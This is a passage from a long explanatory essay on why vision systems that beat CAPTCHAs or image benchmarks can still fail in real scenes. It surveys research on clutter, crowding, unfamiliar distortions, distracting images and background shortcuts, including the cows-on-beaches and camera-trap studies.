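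Mori and Malik acknowledged two of the other limits, that their words had no shading or lighting and "no variation due to 3D pose". Pose matters for their method because a shape context records how the parts of a shape are arranged. A bent "h" keeps its strokes in roughly the same arrangement, but when the woman at the kerb turns sideways, one arm disappears behind her and her outline changes. Lighting matters too, because shadows add edges that belong to no object. Malik and two colleagues had already used shape contexts with good results on several collections of three-dimensional objects, but the CAPTCHA scores are no evidence that the method works on such objects, because nothing in the puzzles was rotated in depth.

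Because the target is always present, a program can sensibly answer with its best match, however poor. Mori and Malik's program outputs the remaining word with the best score, and they describe no minimum score. If a program applied the same rule to a photograph of the street taken after the woman had walked away, it would report the most lifelike mannequin as a pedestrian.

A less obvious advantage is the supply of training examples. A generator chooses the word before drawing the image, so each image comes with its correct label. According to Chellapilla and colleagues, an ordinary desktop processor of the time could draw over 300 eight-character puzzles a second, or more than a million an hour. The Google network that read reCAPTCHA puzzles trained on millions of images. Researchers without access to a site's generator had to label its puzzles by hand. Either way, the program trained on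 images from *D*, the distribution on which it would later be scored.

Tuning a program to one captcha generator can also raise its score. The 2017 Vicarious program read at most 67% of any provider's puzzles, but its developers said that optimizing it for a particular style could raise its accuracy to as much as 90%, according to Live Science's *Robot cracks captchas in minutes*.

### One success in ten thousand

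Designers and attackers of character tests also used a pass mark that would make no sense for a vision system in use. Chellapilla and Simard wanted people to pass a CAPTCHA more than 80% of the time and programs to pass less than once in 10,000 tries. They based the second figure on the cost of an automatic attempt divided by the cost of paying a person to solve the puzzle. Chellapilla and colleagues estimated that requiring a CAPTCHA to open an email account would add at most about 0.002 cents to the cost of each spam message, compared with 0.0025 cents or more per message in a spammer's costs or potential revenue. A puzzle that programs solve more cheaply than hired people do gives a website little protection, even if the programs usually fail.

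A program can therefore break a test without being good at it, or even without looking at the image. Random guesses from EZ-Gimpy's 561 words succeed about 0.18% of the time, roughly 18 times the pass mark. For scientific purposes, von Ahn and colleagues counted only solutions that do better than always giving the most likely answer, which excludes such guessing. Mori and Malik's 92% success rate easily meets this stricter condition, as do the 2004 attacks.

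For a car or a medical device, the failure rate is what matters, and the acceptable rate can be very low. In testimony on autonomous vehicles, the research organization RAND put the 2015 rates for American drivers at 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles, or one death in about 89 million miles. RAND compared a basic test of an autonomous vehicle to a driver's road test, which can show driving skills but can't assess safety.

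Rare failures also take far more evidence to measure. If a vehicle has a probability *p* of a fatal crash in each mile, and the miles are independent, then

P(no fatal crash in *n* miles) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A fleet without any fatal crashes must drive about 3/*p* miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than *p*. Over that distance, a fleet with a rate of *p* would have a 5% chance of having no fatal crashes. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites an analysis by RAND researchers that puts the distance at 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distances.

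The same arithmetic makes it easy to show that someone has broken a CAPTCHA. A program with a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 would have less than a 5% chance of passing even one of 500 puzzles, so a single success in 500 is fairly good evidence that a program's true rate is higher than that.

Crashes per mile and errors per image are not directly comparable. A car takes many images of the same pedestrian, so missing her in one image need not cause a crash. But the extra images may help less than expected. Von Ahn and colleagues note that a website can require two puzzles in a row, which cuts a program's success rate from 10% to 1%. This works because the generator makes a new random choice for the second puzzle. Successive images from a car, however, show the same dark coat in the same dim light, so whatever made the program miss the pedestrian once may make it miss her again.

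### When photographs made an easier test

Despite these limits, testing programs on photographs is not necessarily better. LeCun asked for something like this in 2013, when he wanted Vicarious to report results on a public benchmark of objects. But *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) had already shown that a simple program could do well on a leading photographic benchmark without being able to handle ordinary changes in how an object appears.

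The benchmark was Caltech101, a set of 9,144 images in 101 object categories, such as planes, cars, faces and flamingos, plus a category of backgrounds. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. Several published systems scored above 60%, which researchers took as substantial progress. Pinto and colleagues doubted that progress because nobody had systematically varied the position, size or viewing angle of the objects. Most images were deliberately framed photographs, and the backgrounds differed between categories.

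They compared these systems with a "null" model, which they expected to be bad at recognizing objects. The model is a rough imitation of V1, the first area of the primate cortex to process visual information, where many cells respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. It converts an image to gray and evens out local contrast. It then applies 96 filters, covering 16 orientations and six stripe widths, limits each response to between 0 and 1, and evens out the responses again. Finally, it compresses the results and passes them to a linear classifier, which weighs the filter responses to choose a category. The model has no detailed representation of whole shapes and no special mechanism for recognizing an object that has moved, turned or changed size.

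The model scored 61% with 15 training images per category and 67% with 30, matching or exceeding the five leading systems in the comparison. Pinto and colleagues checked that no image appeared in both the training and test sets, and the model's accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the labels, so a flaw in the procedure is unlikely to explain the scores. A linear classifier working directly on pixel brightness scored only 17% with 30 training images, but that is still more than 17 times the chance rate, which suggests that images in the same category often had a similar layout.

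Pinto and colleagues made a test to find out whether neuroscientists had overlooked a good model of object recognition or the benchmark did not test the hard part of the problem. The test had only two categories, cars and planes, with a handful of objects in each. They rendered the images from three-dimensional computer models, so they could control five viewing parameters covering position, size and rotation. For each level of difficulty, they set a maximum change in every parameter and drew random values within that limit. At the most extreme settings, an object could move by its full width or height, or double in size. They placed the objects on white noise, photographs of scenes, or phase-scrambled scenes, which keep a photograph's mixture of coarse and fine detail but destroy its recognizable shapes.

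The model's accuracy fell quickly with even modest variation and eventually reached chance, 50%, even though choosing between two categories should have been much easier than choosing among 102. Pinto and colleagues had used 100 training images per category, so they repeated the test with 1,530 in case the model had seen too few. The extra images improved performance by only 2.7% at one level of variation on white noise. Adding boats and animals as categories made the decline slightly steeper. The artificial look of the images can't explain the decline, because only the amount of variation increased.

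Pinto and colleagues ran only their own model on the cars and planes, so they did not show that the five leading systems would have failed too. Some of those systems had additional stages for tolerating changes in position and size, and might have done better. The study did show that a high score on Caltech101 could not distinguish a system that tolerated such changes from one that did not. Caltech256, a larger successor, had the same weakness. Their model scored 24% on its 257 categories, which was competitive with early published results.

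Being drawn by a computer therefore did not in itself make character tests poor evidence about vision. In one respect they were more demanding than Caltech101, because their generators could shift, rotate and resize the characters, whereas Caltech101's photographers had chosen where to place their objects. Pinto and colleagues argued that synthetic images may be "more natural" than an arbitrary set of photographs, because the same number of images can cover more of the variation found in the world. With synthetic images, researchers also know the right answers without labelling, can test one source of difficulty at a time, and can increase the variation once a program handles the current level.

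The advantage depends on what researchers choose to vary. Pinto and colleagues acknowledged that their images left out changes in lighting, objects hidden behind others, and objects that bend. They thought the approach of solving a limited version of the problem and then making it harder mattered more than any particular set of images, so they did not propose the cars and planes as a new standard. They also warned against making a test too realistic too soon. If every program fails, as they thought was happening on the detection task of Pascal VOC, another photographic benchmark, researchers can learn little from the scores about which approach is best. The designers of character tests could have increased the difficulty in similar steps, with three-dimensional letters that turned in depth, light from one side, and some images with no letters.

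## Why training on one kind of clutter does not carry over to another

A network trained on images with one kind of clutter usually learns to handle that kind but few others. Experiments published in 2017 and 2018 showed this with digits, noisy photographs and objects pasted into scenes. Newer models trained on far more data handle unfamiliar distortions better, but irrelevant objects still cause errors.

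### How a neighbor affects the answer

A filter in a convolutional network responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs, on the target or on something beside it. Many networks then apply pooling, which replaces the responses in a small region with their maximum or average. This keeps the result nearly the same when the target moves slightly, but it discards the information about which object produced each response.

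Suppose a network must distinguish a 4 from a 6 using two filters, one for straight strokes and one for closed loops. A single pooling region keeps the highest response of each filter. The classifier subtracts the stroke response from the loop response and outputs "6" if the result is positive. A nearby digit 1 produces a stroke response of 1.0 and a loop response of 0.

| In the pooling region | Stroke | Loop | Loop minus stroke | Answer |
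|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 alone | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 4 |
| 6 alone | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 | 6 |
| 6 beside a 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 4 (wrong) |

The 6 still produces its strong loop response, but the 1 adds a strong stroke response, and the classifier was never trained on that combination. Averaging has the same problem. If the region covers two positions, a 6 scores +0.35 beside a blank but −0.15 beside a 1.

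Training with a 1 beside every target would fix this error. The stroke response would always be 1.0, so the classifier would learn to ignore it and output "6" whenever the loop response was above, say, 0.6. But if the neighbor were then changed to a 9, with a loop response of 0.9, the network would classify every 4 as a 6. Real networks have many more filters and pooling regions, so they keep more information, but they can learn the same kind of narrow rule.

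Moazzezi (2014) called the general problem "background interference" in *A hierarchical framework for object recognition*. His example was a network that learns from images of single digits and fails when a test image contains several, even if they don't overlap.

### Digits with neighbors

In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) measured how much nearby objects impair a network's recognition of a target. Psychologists use "crowding" to mean failing to recognize an object because other objects, called flankers, are close to it without covering it. The networks had to identify handwritten even digits from MNIST. The flankers were odd digits, letters in decorative typefaces, or handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Each target or flanker was 120 pixels across, in an image 1,920 pixels square. The target appeared alone, with a flanker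 on one side, or between two identical flankers.

Networks trained on isolated digits made more errors when there were more flankers or the flankers were closer. Volokitin and colleagues attributed the effect of distance mainly to pooling. Odd digits caused slightly more errors than Omniglot characters, which look less like the targets. The decorative letters caused many more errors than either, although they looked least like handwritten digits. They had about twice as many white pixels and many more edges, so they probably activated the filters more strongly. Clutter can therefore interfere either by resembling the target or by producing many responses.

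Removing most of the pooling did not solve the problem. A network with very little pooling was worse at naming isolated digits, probably because pooling helps a network learn to tolerate changes in position.

The researchers then trained networks on images with two odd digits, one on each side of the target and 120 pixels away from it. When the test images had the same spacing, the networks recognized flanked digits better than isolated ones. When the flankers were 240 pixels away, accuracy fell below the level for isolated digits. Greater spacing had made the task easier for networks trained on isolated digits, so the drop must have come from the unfamiliar arrangement.

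Volokitin and colleagues concluded that a network would need training on every possible arrangement of target and flankers, which is infeasible. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because they trained with only one spacing, and a network trained on a range of spacings might have recognized targets at the spacings in between. But street scenes also vary in the number, type and position of their objects, so even a large training set covers few of the combinations.

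They also tested an "eccentricity-dependent" network, modeled on the eye, which resolves fine detail only near the center of gaze. The network takes eleven square crops around the same point, from 60 to 1,920 pixels wide, and shrinks them all to 60 pixels. After training on isolated digits, one version could recognize a digit embedded in a photograph of a place if the digit was near the center, while an ordinary convolutional network could not. But the ordinary network received the whole image shrunk to 60 pixels, which left each digit less than four pixels wide, so lost detail may partly explain its failure. The eccentricity-dependent network also needs another system to aim it at the target. The glimpse model of Mnih and colleagues learned to aim at digits, but finding the pedestrian is much of the task on a busy street.

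### From one noise to another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found an even sharper failure with photographs. People and networks sorted images into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. The images were distorted in twelve ways, including blur, low contrast, rotation and noise. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit further processing, and gave almost 83,000 answers in total. Three leading networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when only the colors changed, but worse on all the other distortions.

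Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, on distorted images from the start. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the kind of distortion it was trained on. In 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues had similarly found that networks trained on one kind of warp or arc equaled or beat people at recognizing single characters with that kind of clutter. They had not tested their networks on a different kind, but Geirhos and colleagues did.

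Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to the brightness of each pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. In one study, a network trained on either type performed close to chance on the other. The researchers had no formal human data for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would do about equally well on both.

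Training on more distortions barely helped networks handle a new one. Two networks each learned eight kinds of image, with one of the two noises left out, and reached high accuracy on all eight. On the missing noise they scored only 11% to 14%. A network trained on that noise alone scored over 70%, so the images still held enough information and the design could learn to use it.

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier paper from the same group, suggests that training may not carry over because networks treat noise as part of an object's texture, while people perceive it as a layer in front of the object. This would be a failure of figure-ground segregation. It would also fit the behavior of one of the 2018 networks, which labeled nearly every image with strong uniform noise "bottle". The explanation is still a conjecture, because wrong answers don't directly show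 how a network represents noise.

### The elephant in the living room

Noise covers the whole image, but most clutter on a street consists of separate objects. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other photographs. They ran object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them, on the altered images. The objects and photographs all came from COCO, the collection the detectors had been trained on.

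The best-known example comes from "The Elephant in the Room," which moved an image of an elephant around a picture of a living room. A leading detector missed the elephant in some positions and labeled it a chair in another. Its results for other objects also changed, even when the elephant did not overlap them. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabeled a chair as a couch.

The researchers chose such examples because they were striking, so their figures for 29 images are a better guide to how common the problem was. They moved a pasted object across each image in steps of five pixels and checked whether the detector still found the original objects in the same places. By a fairly loose standard, the detections changed at 20.6% of positions. The figure fell to 6.7% when they left out positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of any original object, and to 4.5%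 when they left out all positions with any overlap. Most of the changes therefore happened because the pasted object covered the original ones, which would also make the task harder for people, but this doesn't explain the changes that occurred without overlap.

Rosenfeld and colleagues studied a photograph in which a detector mistook a partly hidden cat for a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's bounding box did not change the label. When they also blanked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The detector's classification therefore drew on features of the cat, the rest of its box and the area outside. A rectangular box around an animal nearly always contains some background, and features near the box's edge can draw on pixels outside it.

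A pasted object can also affect distant detections when the detector removes duplicates. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for an object and keep only the one with the highest confidence score. If the pasted object lowers one box's score, the detector may keep a different box instead, and that can change which boxes it keeps farther away.

Two objections apply to the pasted images. They combine objects that rarely occur together, and the cut edges look unnatural. *The Elephant in the Room* addresses the first objection by copying an object to another place in the same photograph. Detectors still made errors, such as labeling a cow's foot near a television as a remote control. The paper leaves the second objection open. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) used image-generation software to paint objects into street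 scenes, which should produce fewer unnatural edges. Grounding DINO, a newer detector that takes a written description of what to find, also missed objects in these scenes. Whether it missed them depended more on their location than on what they were. For example, it could find a robot on one part of a road and miss it on another.

### How crowding differs in people

People also make errors in clutter, but crowding has little effect at the center of gaze and becomes a serious problem to the side. According to Bouma's law, a flanker interferes if its distance from the target is less than about half the target's distance from the point of gaze. If a person looks 10 degrees away from a letter, flankers within about 5 degrees of the letter will make it harder to recognize. People can usually escape crowding by looking directly at the object. An ordinary convolutional network applies the same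 filters everywhere, so clutter affected the networks that Volokitin and colleagues tested about equally across the image.

The distance between the target and its flankers also affects people and networks differently. *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) reports a test of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with a flanker on each side of the target. By Bouma's law, people should recover their accuracy without flankers once the flankers are about 29 pixels away. The network did not come close to recovering its own, even at the largest distance tested.

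Adding clutter can even help people. In a common test, they view two vertical line segments, one above the other, and say whether the lower one is shifted left or right. Flanking lines make this much harder. But *Does surface completion fail to support uncrowding?* describes how performance improves when the flanking lines are longer, and improves further when more long lines are added. This effect, called uncrowding, may occur because people group the long lines together and separate them from the target.

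Simple pooling can't explain uncrowding, in which adding flankers makes the target easier to recognize. With maximum pooling, another flanker can only raise a filter's response or leave it unchanged, and with average pooling it makes the target a smaller share of the total. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* argues that researchers should reject any model of human vision that does not produce both crowding and uncrowding. That standard makes sense for a model of the brain, but a car's vision system would be better without any crowding.

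People and networks also differ on ordinary recognition tasks. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet resemble people and rhesus monkeys in which objects they confuse on average, such as camels and dogs. But when the same objects appear at varied angles on unrelated photographic backgrounds, the networks have trouble with different individual images than people do. Monkeys match people much better image by image, and training the networks further on similar images did not close the gap. Networks can therefore confuse the same objects as people on average and still recognize objects in a different way.

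### Changing the network

One proposed remedy is recurrence, in which a network processes information repeatedly or sends it from later layers back to earlier ones. In a feedforward network, information moves only forward, so a late layer that has identified a row of lines as a group can't make an early layer separate them from the target. *Beyond Bouma's window* gives this as a reason to expect such networks to show crowding but not uncrowding. *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* presents recurrent capsule networks as an alternative. According to *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, models built to support grouping reproduce some aspects of uncrowding, while standard networks do not.

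Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) showed that recurrence is not strictly necessary. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, they trained VGG19, a feedforward network pretrained on ImageNet, on the line-shift task. The target and flankers were side by side in the training images, but in the test images the target was inside the flankers. When the researchers trained only a final classifier, accuracy fell to chance with any flankers present. When they retrained the entire network, some versions did badly with one flanker and better with more, as people do.

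Those versions had applied what they learned to an arrangement absent from their training. But of the eight networks, seven learned the task, and only about two of those showed the effect clearly. Feedforward networks can learn to group objects, but this training did not reliably teach them to. Recurrence may still play a role, since *Dynamics of vision* reports that in human experiments, grouping takes longer than crowding.

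Self-attention, which vision transformers use to combine information from any patches of an image, might also help a network connect the parts of an object. Doshi and colleagues tested this by hiding a chain of 12 aligned stripe patterns among randomly oriented ones, 256 patterns in all. A vision transformer using only features learned from ordinary photographs correctly judged whether a chain was present 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A standard convolutional network reached about 69%. AlexNet, an older convolutional network, reached 94% after they retrained it for the task. A network with self-attention can compare distant patches, but it still has to learn which ones belong together.

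Other researchers have built knowledge of objects into the program. Moazzezi's method describes a digit as a combination of loops, arcs and lines. Random clutter is unlikely to form such a combination, so finding one is better evidence of a digit than finding a single stroke. He reported that the method could learn from images of single digits and then recognize digits among other objects. Vicarious built a program that separated an object's outline from its surface and background. Both programs' successes were on characters, which have much simpler shapes than pedestrians.

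### What larger training sets changed

The largest change since 2018 has been in the training data. Many vision models now learn from hundreds of millions or billions of images from the web. They do much better on older tests such as ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artifacts to photographs. But web images contain these distortions too, so good scores may simply reflect training on similar images.

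In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear in web collections. Several are forms of clutter. One covers the object with geometric shapes, another adds patches from other images, and a third rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures. They tested 58 models and 19 people on 16 categories, with distortions ranging from nearly harmless to severe enough that either people or a reference model performed at chance. The best models matched or outperformed the best people.

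This is strong evidence that the near-chance performance Geirhos and colleagues found on unfamiliar distortions in 2018 is no longer inevitable. But it doesn't show that web-scale training is sufficient, since nine models trained on the same huge collection differed far more on the new distortions than on older tests. Larger models aren't necessarily more robust either. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that in the CLIP family, which learns from images paired with text, larger models were generally less stable under common image changes than smaller ones. It also found that vision transformers were generally more stable than ResNet-type networks.

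Vision-language models have also become better at handling familiar distortions. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common types, presumably because their training data included similar images, but less so to noise, blur and snow. They still do poorly on some clutter that people handle well, including the fragmented and overlapping characters in *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025).

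*Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that irrelevant objects lowered the accuracy of vision-language models that write out intermediate steps before answering, without making their reasoning much longer. Accuracy fell most when the objects' meaning conflicted with the target's, and little or not at all when it agreed.

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how such interference occurs, using separate images as distractors instead of objects within one scene. They gave three fairly small vision-language models over 9,000 multiple-choice questions, each answerable from one image. Adding five irrelevant images cut average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Five black images of the same size cut it by 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the distractors' content, not the longer input.

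The models had trouble both finding the right image and ignoring the others once they had found it. Telling one model, Qwen2.5-VL, which image to use recovered only 18% of the lost accuracy, while removing the other images after it had chosen correctly restored all of it. The researchers traced the interference by blocking connections inside the model. Blocking the path from the distractors to the model's representation of the text, in its middle layers, corrected 47% of the errors that the distractors had caused and spoiled 5% of the answers that had been right. Blocking connections between the images corrected only 10% and spoiled 57%. Irrelevant features were therefore mixing with the model's representation of the question, much as a flanker's features mix with the target's in a pooling region.

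Huynh and colleagues used this finding to test a different way of training with clutter. They trained Qwen2.5-VL to keep the probabilities it gave each possible answer when distractors were present close to those it gave without them. With five distractors, its score rose by an average of 16 points on a strict measure, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly wherever the right choice appears in the list. Its accuracy on single images did not fall, and its middle layers gave less weight to the distractors, although the training had not directly required this.

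## When the background predicts the answer

The generator of a character test chooses the letters and the background separately. A mottled texture is as likely to appear behind "horse" as behind "house", so it may hide the word but gives no clue to what it is. In photographs, the surroundings often do give a clue, because cows usually stand in fields and boats usually float on water. A program that uses these clues scores higher when the test photographs resemble the training ones, but can be misled when they don't.

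*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the example of a commercial image-labeling service that labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the service's top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For another seaside photograph, the closest label was "mammal". Grass is a shortcut for recognizing cows, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training images but not elsewhere. Shortcuts can also be things other than scenery, such as a hospital's own markings in a medical image.

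### Weighing the animal against the beach

Suppose a program must decide whether a photograph shows a cow or a horse. Let *F* be the appearance of the animal (the foreground) and *B* the background. If the two are independent once the animal is known, Bayes' rule gives

P(cow | image) / P(horse | image) = [P(cow) / P(horse)] × [P(*F* | cow) / P(*F* | horse)] × [P(*B* | cow) / P(*B* | horse)]

The first factor is the prior odds, which are 1:1 if cows and horses are equally common. The second compares how likely each animal is to look like the one in the picture, and here it is 4:1 in favor of a cow. The third compares how often each animal appears against this background. If 0.5% of the cows in the training photographs are on beaches, compared with 10% of the horses, the third factor for a beach is 1:20, which favors a horse.

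| Background | Prior odds | Foreground | Background | Cow : horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 1:1 | 4:1 | 2:1 | 8:1 |
| Beach | 1:1 | 4:1 | 1:20 | 1:5 |
| Unrelated to the animal | 1:1 | 4:1 | 1:1 | 4:1 |

The program labels the animal on the beach a "horse", although the animal itself looks more like a cow. In a character test, the last factor is always 1 because the background texture doesn't favor any particular word.

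Treating a cow's appearance and its background as independent is a simplification. Strong light on a beach also changes how a cow looks, and a background usually consists of several related cues. If a program counted sand and sea as two separate pieces of evidence, each 1:20 against a cow, it would get odds of 1:100, even though the two nearly always appear together. Training rewards a neural network for using any cue that helps predict the label, although the network doesn't calculate these factors one by one.

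### How much the background gives away

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, tested how well a network could identify hidden objects. They covered each labeled object in ImageNet photographs from 1,000 categories with a black rectangle. They then trained AlexNet on about 289,000 of these images, leaving out those in which the rectangle filled more than half the picture. The network identified the hidden object correctly 14.41% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The correct answer was among its top five guesses 29.62% of the time.

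An AlexNet trained on ordinary photographs scored 3.83% on the same blacked-out images. Either it had learned less from backgrounds, because the object was usually visible in its training images, or the unfamiliar black rectangles disrupted its predictions. The experiment showed that backgrounds contain a lot of information about objects, but not how much of it a network trained on ordinary photographs uses.

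Zhu and colleagues also compared the networks with people. They merged the 1,000 categories into 127 broader ones, because few people can tell so many breeds and species apart. Volunteers who knew the categories then labeled 256 images, spending about two minutes on each.

| Visible part | People | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 18.36% | 41.65% |
| Object only | 81.25% | 75.32% |

The network did better than people on backgrounds but worse on objects. Some of its lead on backgrounds may come from practice, since it had trained on hundreds of thousands of images with the object missing and the volunteers had not. People were still right about backgrounds far more often than the 1 in 127 expected from guessing, so they can use context too.

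Networks rely on the background more for some categories than for others. *Corner Cases* (2025) lists snorkels, bobsleds and volleyballs among the ImageNet categories that networks recognize largely by their surroundings. Networks recognize box turtles and several dog breeds mainly by the animal itself.

### The same object on another background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested whether backgrounds still influence a network when the object is visible. The researchers sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In the other, it came from a photograph of a randomly chosen class. Both versions had the same objects and similar flaws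 from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of matching the background to the object's class.

Networks trained on the nine classes were 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds. Networks trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 points. Xiao and colleagues checked whether finer categories or more training images explained the smaller loss, but found no evidence for either.

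They also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. A single insect background made one network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often ordinary photographs cause such errors.

They also report that about 35% of images "require" their backgrounds, meaning that the network classified the original photograph correctly but failed when the same object was on a random background. This figure probably overstates the need for context, because a random background can mislead the network as well as remove a helpful cue, and pasting the object onto a new background may also hurt accuracy.

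Even backgrounds that contain no information about the object can cause errors. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, replaced the backgrounds in Pascal VOC photographs with plain white or with textures. Accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white and 46% on textures. A texture should give no clue to the object, as in a character test, so these networks were also failing to separate the object from unfamiliar clutter. Xiao and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of pasted image is therefore better evidence that networks rely on the background as a shortcut than a drop in accuracy when the background is replaced.

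Both groups found that more accurate networks made more use of backgrounds but lost less accuracy when the backgrounds changed. Sehwag and colleagues tested 32 networks on ImageNet. With the object whited out, ResNet-18 was right 0.89% of the time, while a much larger network trained on about a billion images was right 5.88% of the time. Yet white and textured backgrounds affected the more accurate networks less. The odds calculation suggests how a network can use backgrounds more and still depend on them less. If the animal gives a better network evidence of 100:1 for a cow instead of 4:1, a beach that counts 1:20 against a cow still leaves odds of 5:1 in favor.

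Newer models show the same dependence. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. They removed the original object from each of 1,137 scenes, filled the hole with matching scenery, and pasted objects onto the resulting backgrounds. They ranked each pairing by how different the pasted object was from the original. They measured this difference using ten trained classifiers, which represent each category as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar categories.

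Every model became less accurate as the mismatch grew, by about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant pairings. The decline remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. But measuring the mismatch with a dictionary-like hierarchy of words produced a different curve, so the result concerns similarity as image classifiers represent it, which may differ from people's judgments. For some backgrounds, most often scenes with human surroundings, accuracy rose with the mismatch. Bersch and colleagues could not explain this reversal.

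Their control tests give a current estimate of how much context contributes. Placing objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds lowered models' accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs. When given only the backgrounds, six representative models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average. This is close to the 14.41% that AlexNet had reached, though these models had not been trained on images with the object removed. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the newer images kept the scenery right up to the object's outline and had no black rectangles.

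Bersch and colleagues also looked inside several vision transformers and found that in some errors, many image patches indicated the correct object. In these cases, the main model they studied nearly always ranked the correct category among its top five. A rule that promoted the second choice when the patches supporting it formed a compact cluster raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers chose the rule's settings on the same images, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. At greater mismatches, most of the loss in accuracy came instead from errors in which few patches indicated the correct object.

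### Cameras that stay in one place

Beery and colleagues used unaltered photographs from camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to photograph any animal that triggers a heat or motion sensor. Because the camera doesn't move, thousands of photographs can share nearly the same background. Each location also has its own mix of species. If bobcats are common at one location, a network can learn to associate the rocks there with bobcats, but that association won't help it recognize bobcats at another location.

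The researchers chose 20 locations in the American Southwest, which had 57,868 images in total. They trained a network on images from 10 of the locations, then tested it on images taken at those locations on other days and on images from nine new locations. The table shows how often the network misidentified the animal in two experiments, one using whole images and the other using only the part of each image inside a box around the animal.

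| Input | Familiar locations | New locations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points |
| Box around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points |

The familiar and new locations had much the same species overall, so a different mix of animals probably doesn't explain the increase in errors. Cropping removed most of the background and halved the difference in percentage points, but the error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the background outside the box can't be the only cause. Lighting, camera angle and the vegetation inside the box also change from place to place. Cropping also makes a small or distant animal larger in the network's input, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to removing the background.

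Biologists can partly work around this problem. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using a general animal detector to find the animals, then training a classifier on a fairly small set of labeled images from the new region. These images include the new backgrounds and species missing from the original training set. Researchers are still working on classifiers that transfer to new regions without this local training. *WildIng* (2026) tests one on camera trap images from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

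### Polar bears on grass

Training on far more photographs might weaken shortcuts, since a collection from the whole web should include some cows on beaches. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this on CLIP in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. CLIP learns from captioned web images and can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of an ice bear" and choosing the best match.

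The researchers collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and, for each species, kept the background on which it did best and the one on which it did worst, provided the accuracies differed by more than five points. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. That model recognized 97.62% of polar bears on snow but 70.91% on grass, and 87.76% of vultures against the sky but 41.84% in trees.

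Every other CLIP model tested also did worse on the harder backgrounds. Larger models generally lost less, but more data alone made little difference. For one mid-sized design, increasing the training set from 400 million to two billion images reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, while a carefully filtered set of two billion reduced it to 14.4. A larger web collection may contain more cows on beaches, but if it also contains many more cows on grass, the ratio the model learns may hardly change.

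Wang and colleagues also report that models trained on ImageNet were more robust on this test than CLIP. The comparison favors ImageNet models because the researchers selected the photographs based on a CLIP model's errors, so models with different weaknesses should lose less accuracy. *From What to How* (2025) used another set of misleading images, including known artifacts of ImageNet, and found CLIP more robust than simple classifiers trained on labels. The ranking therefore depends partly on which model's shortcuts the test was designed to expose.

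It is also uncertain how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone can't explain the drop. For example, a vulture in a tree usually has its wings folded, so its shape differs from that of a vulture in flight.

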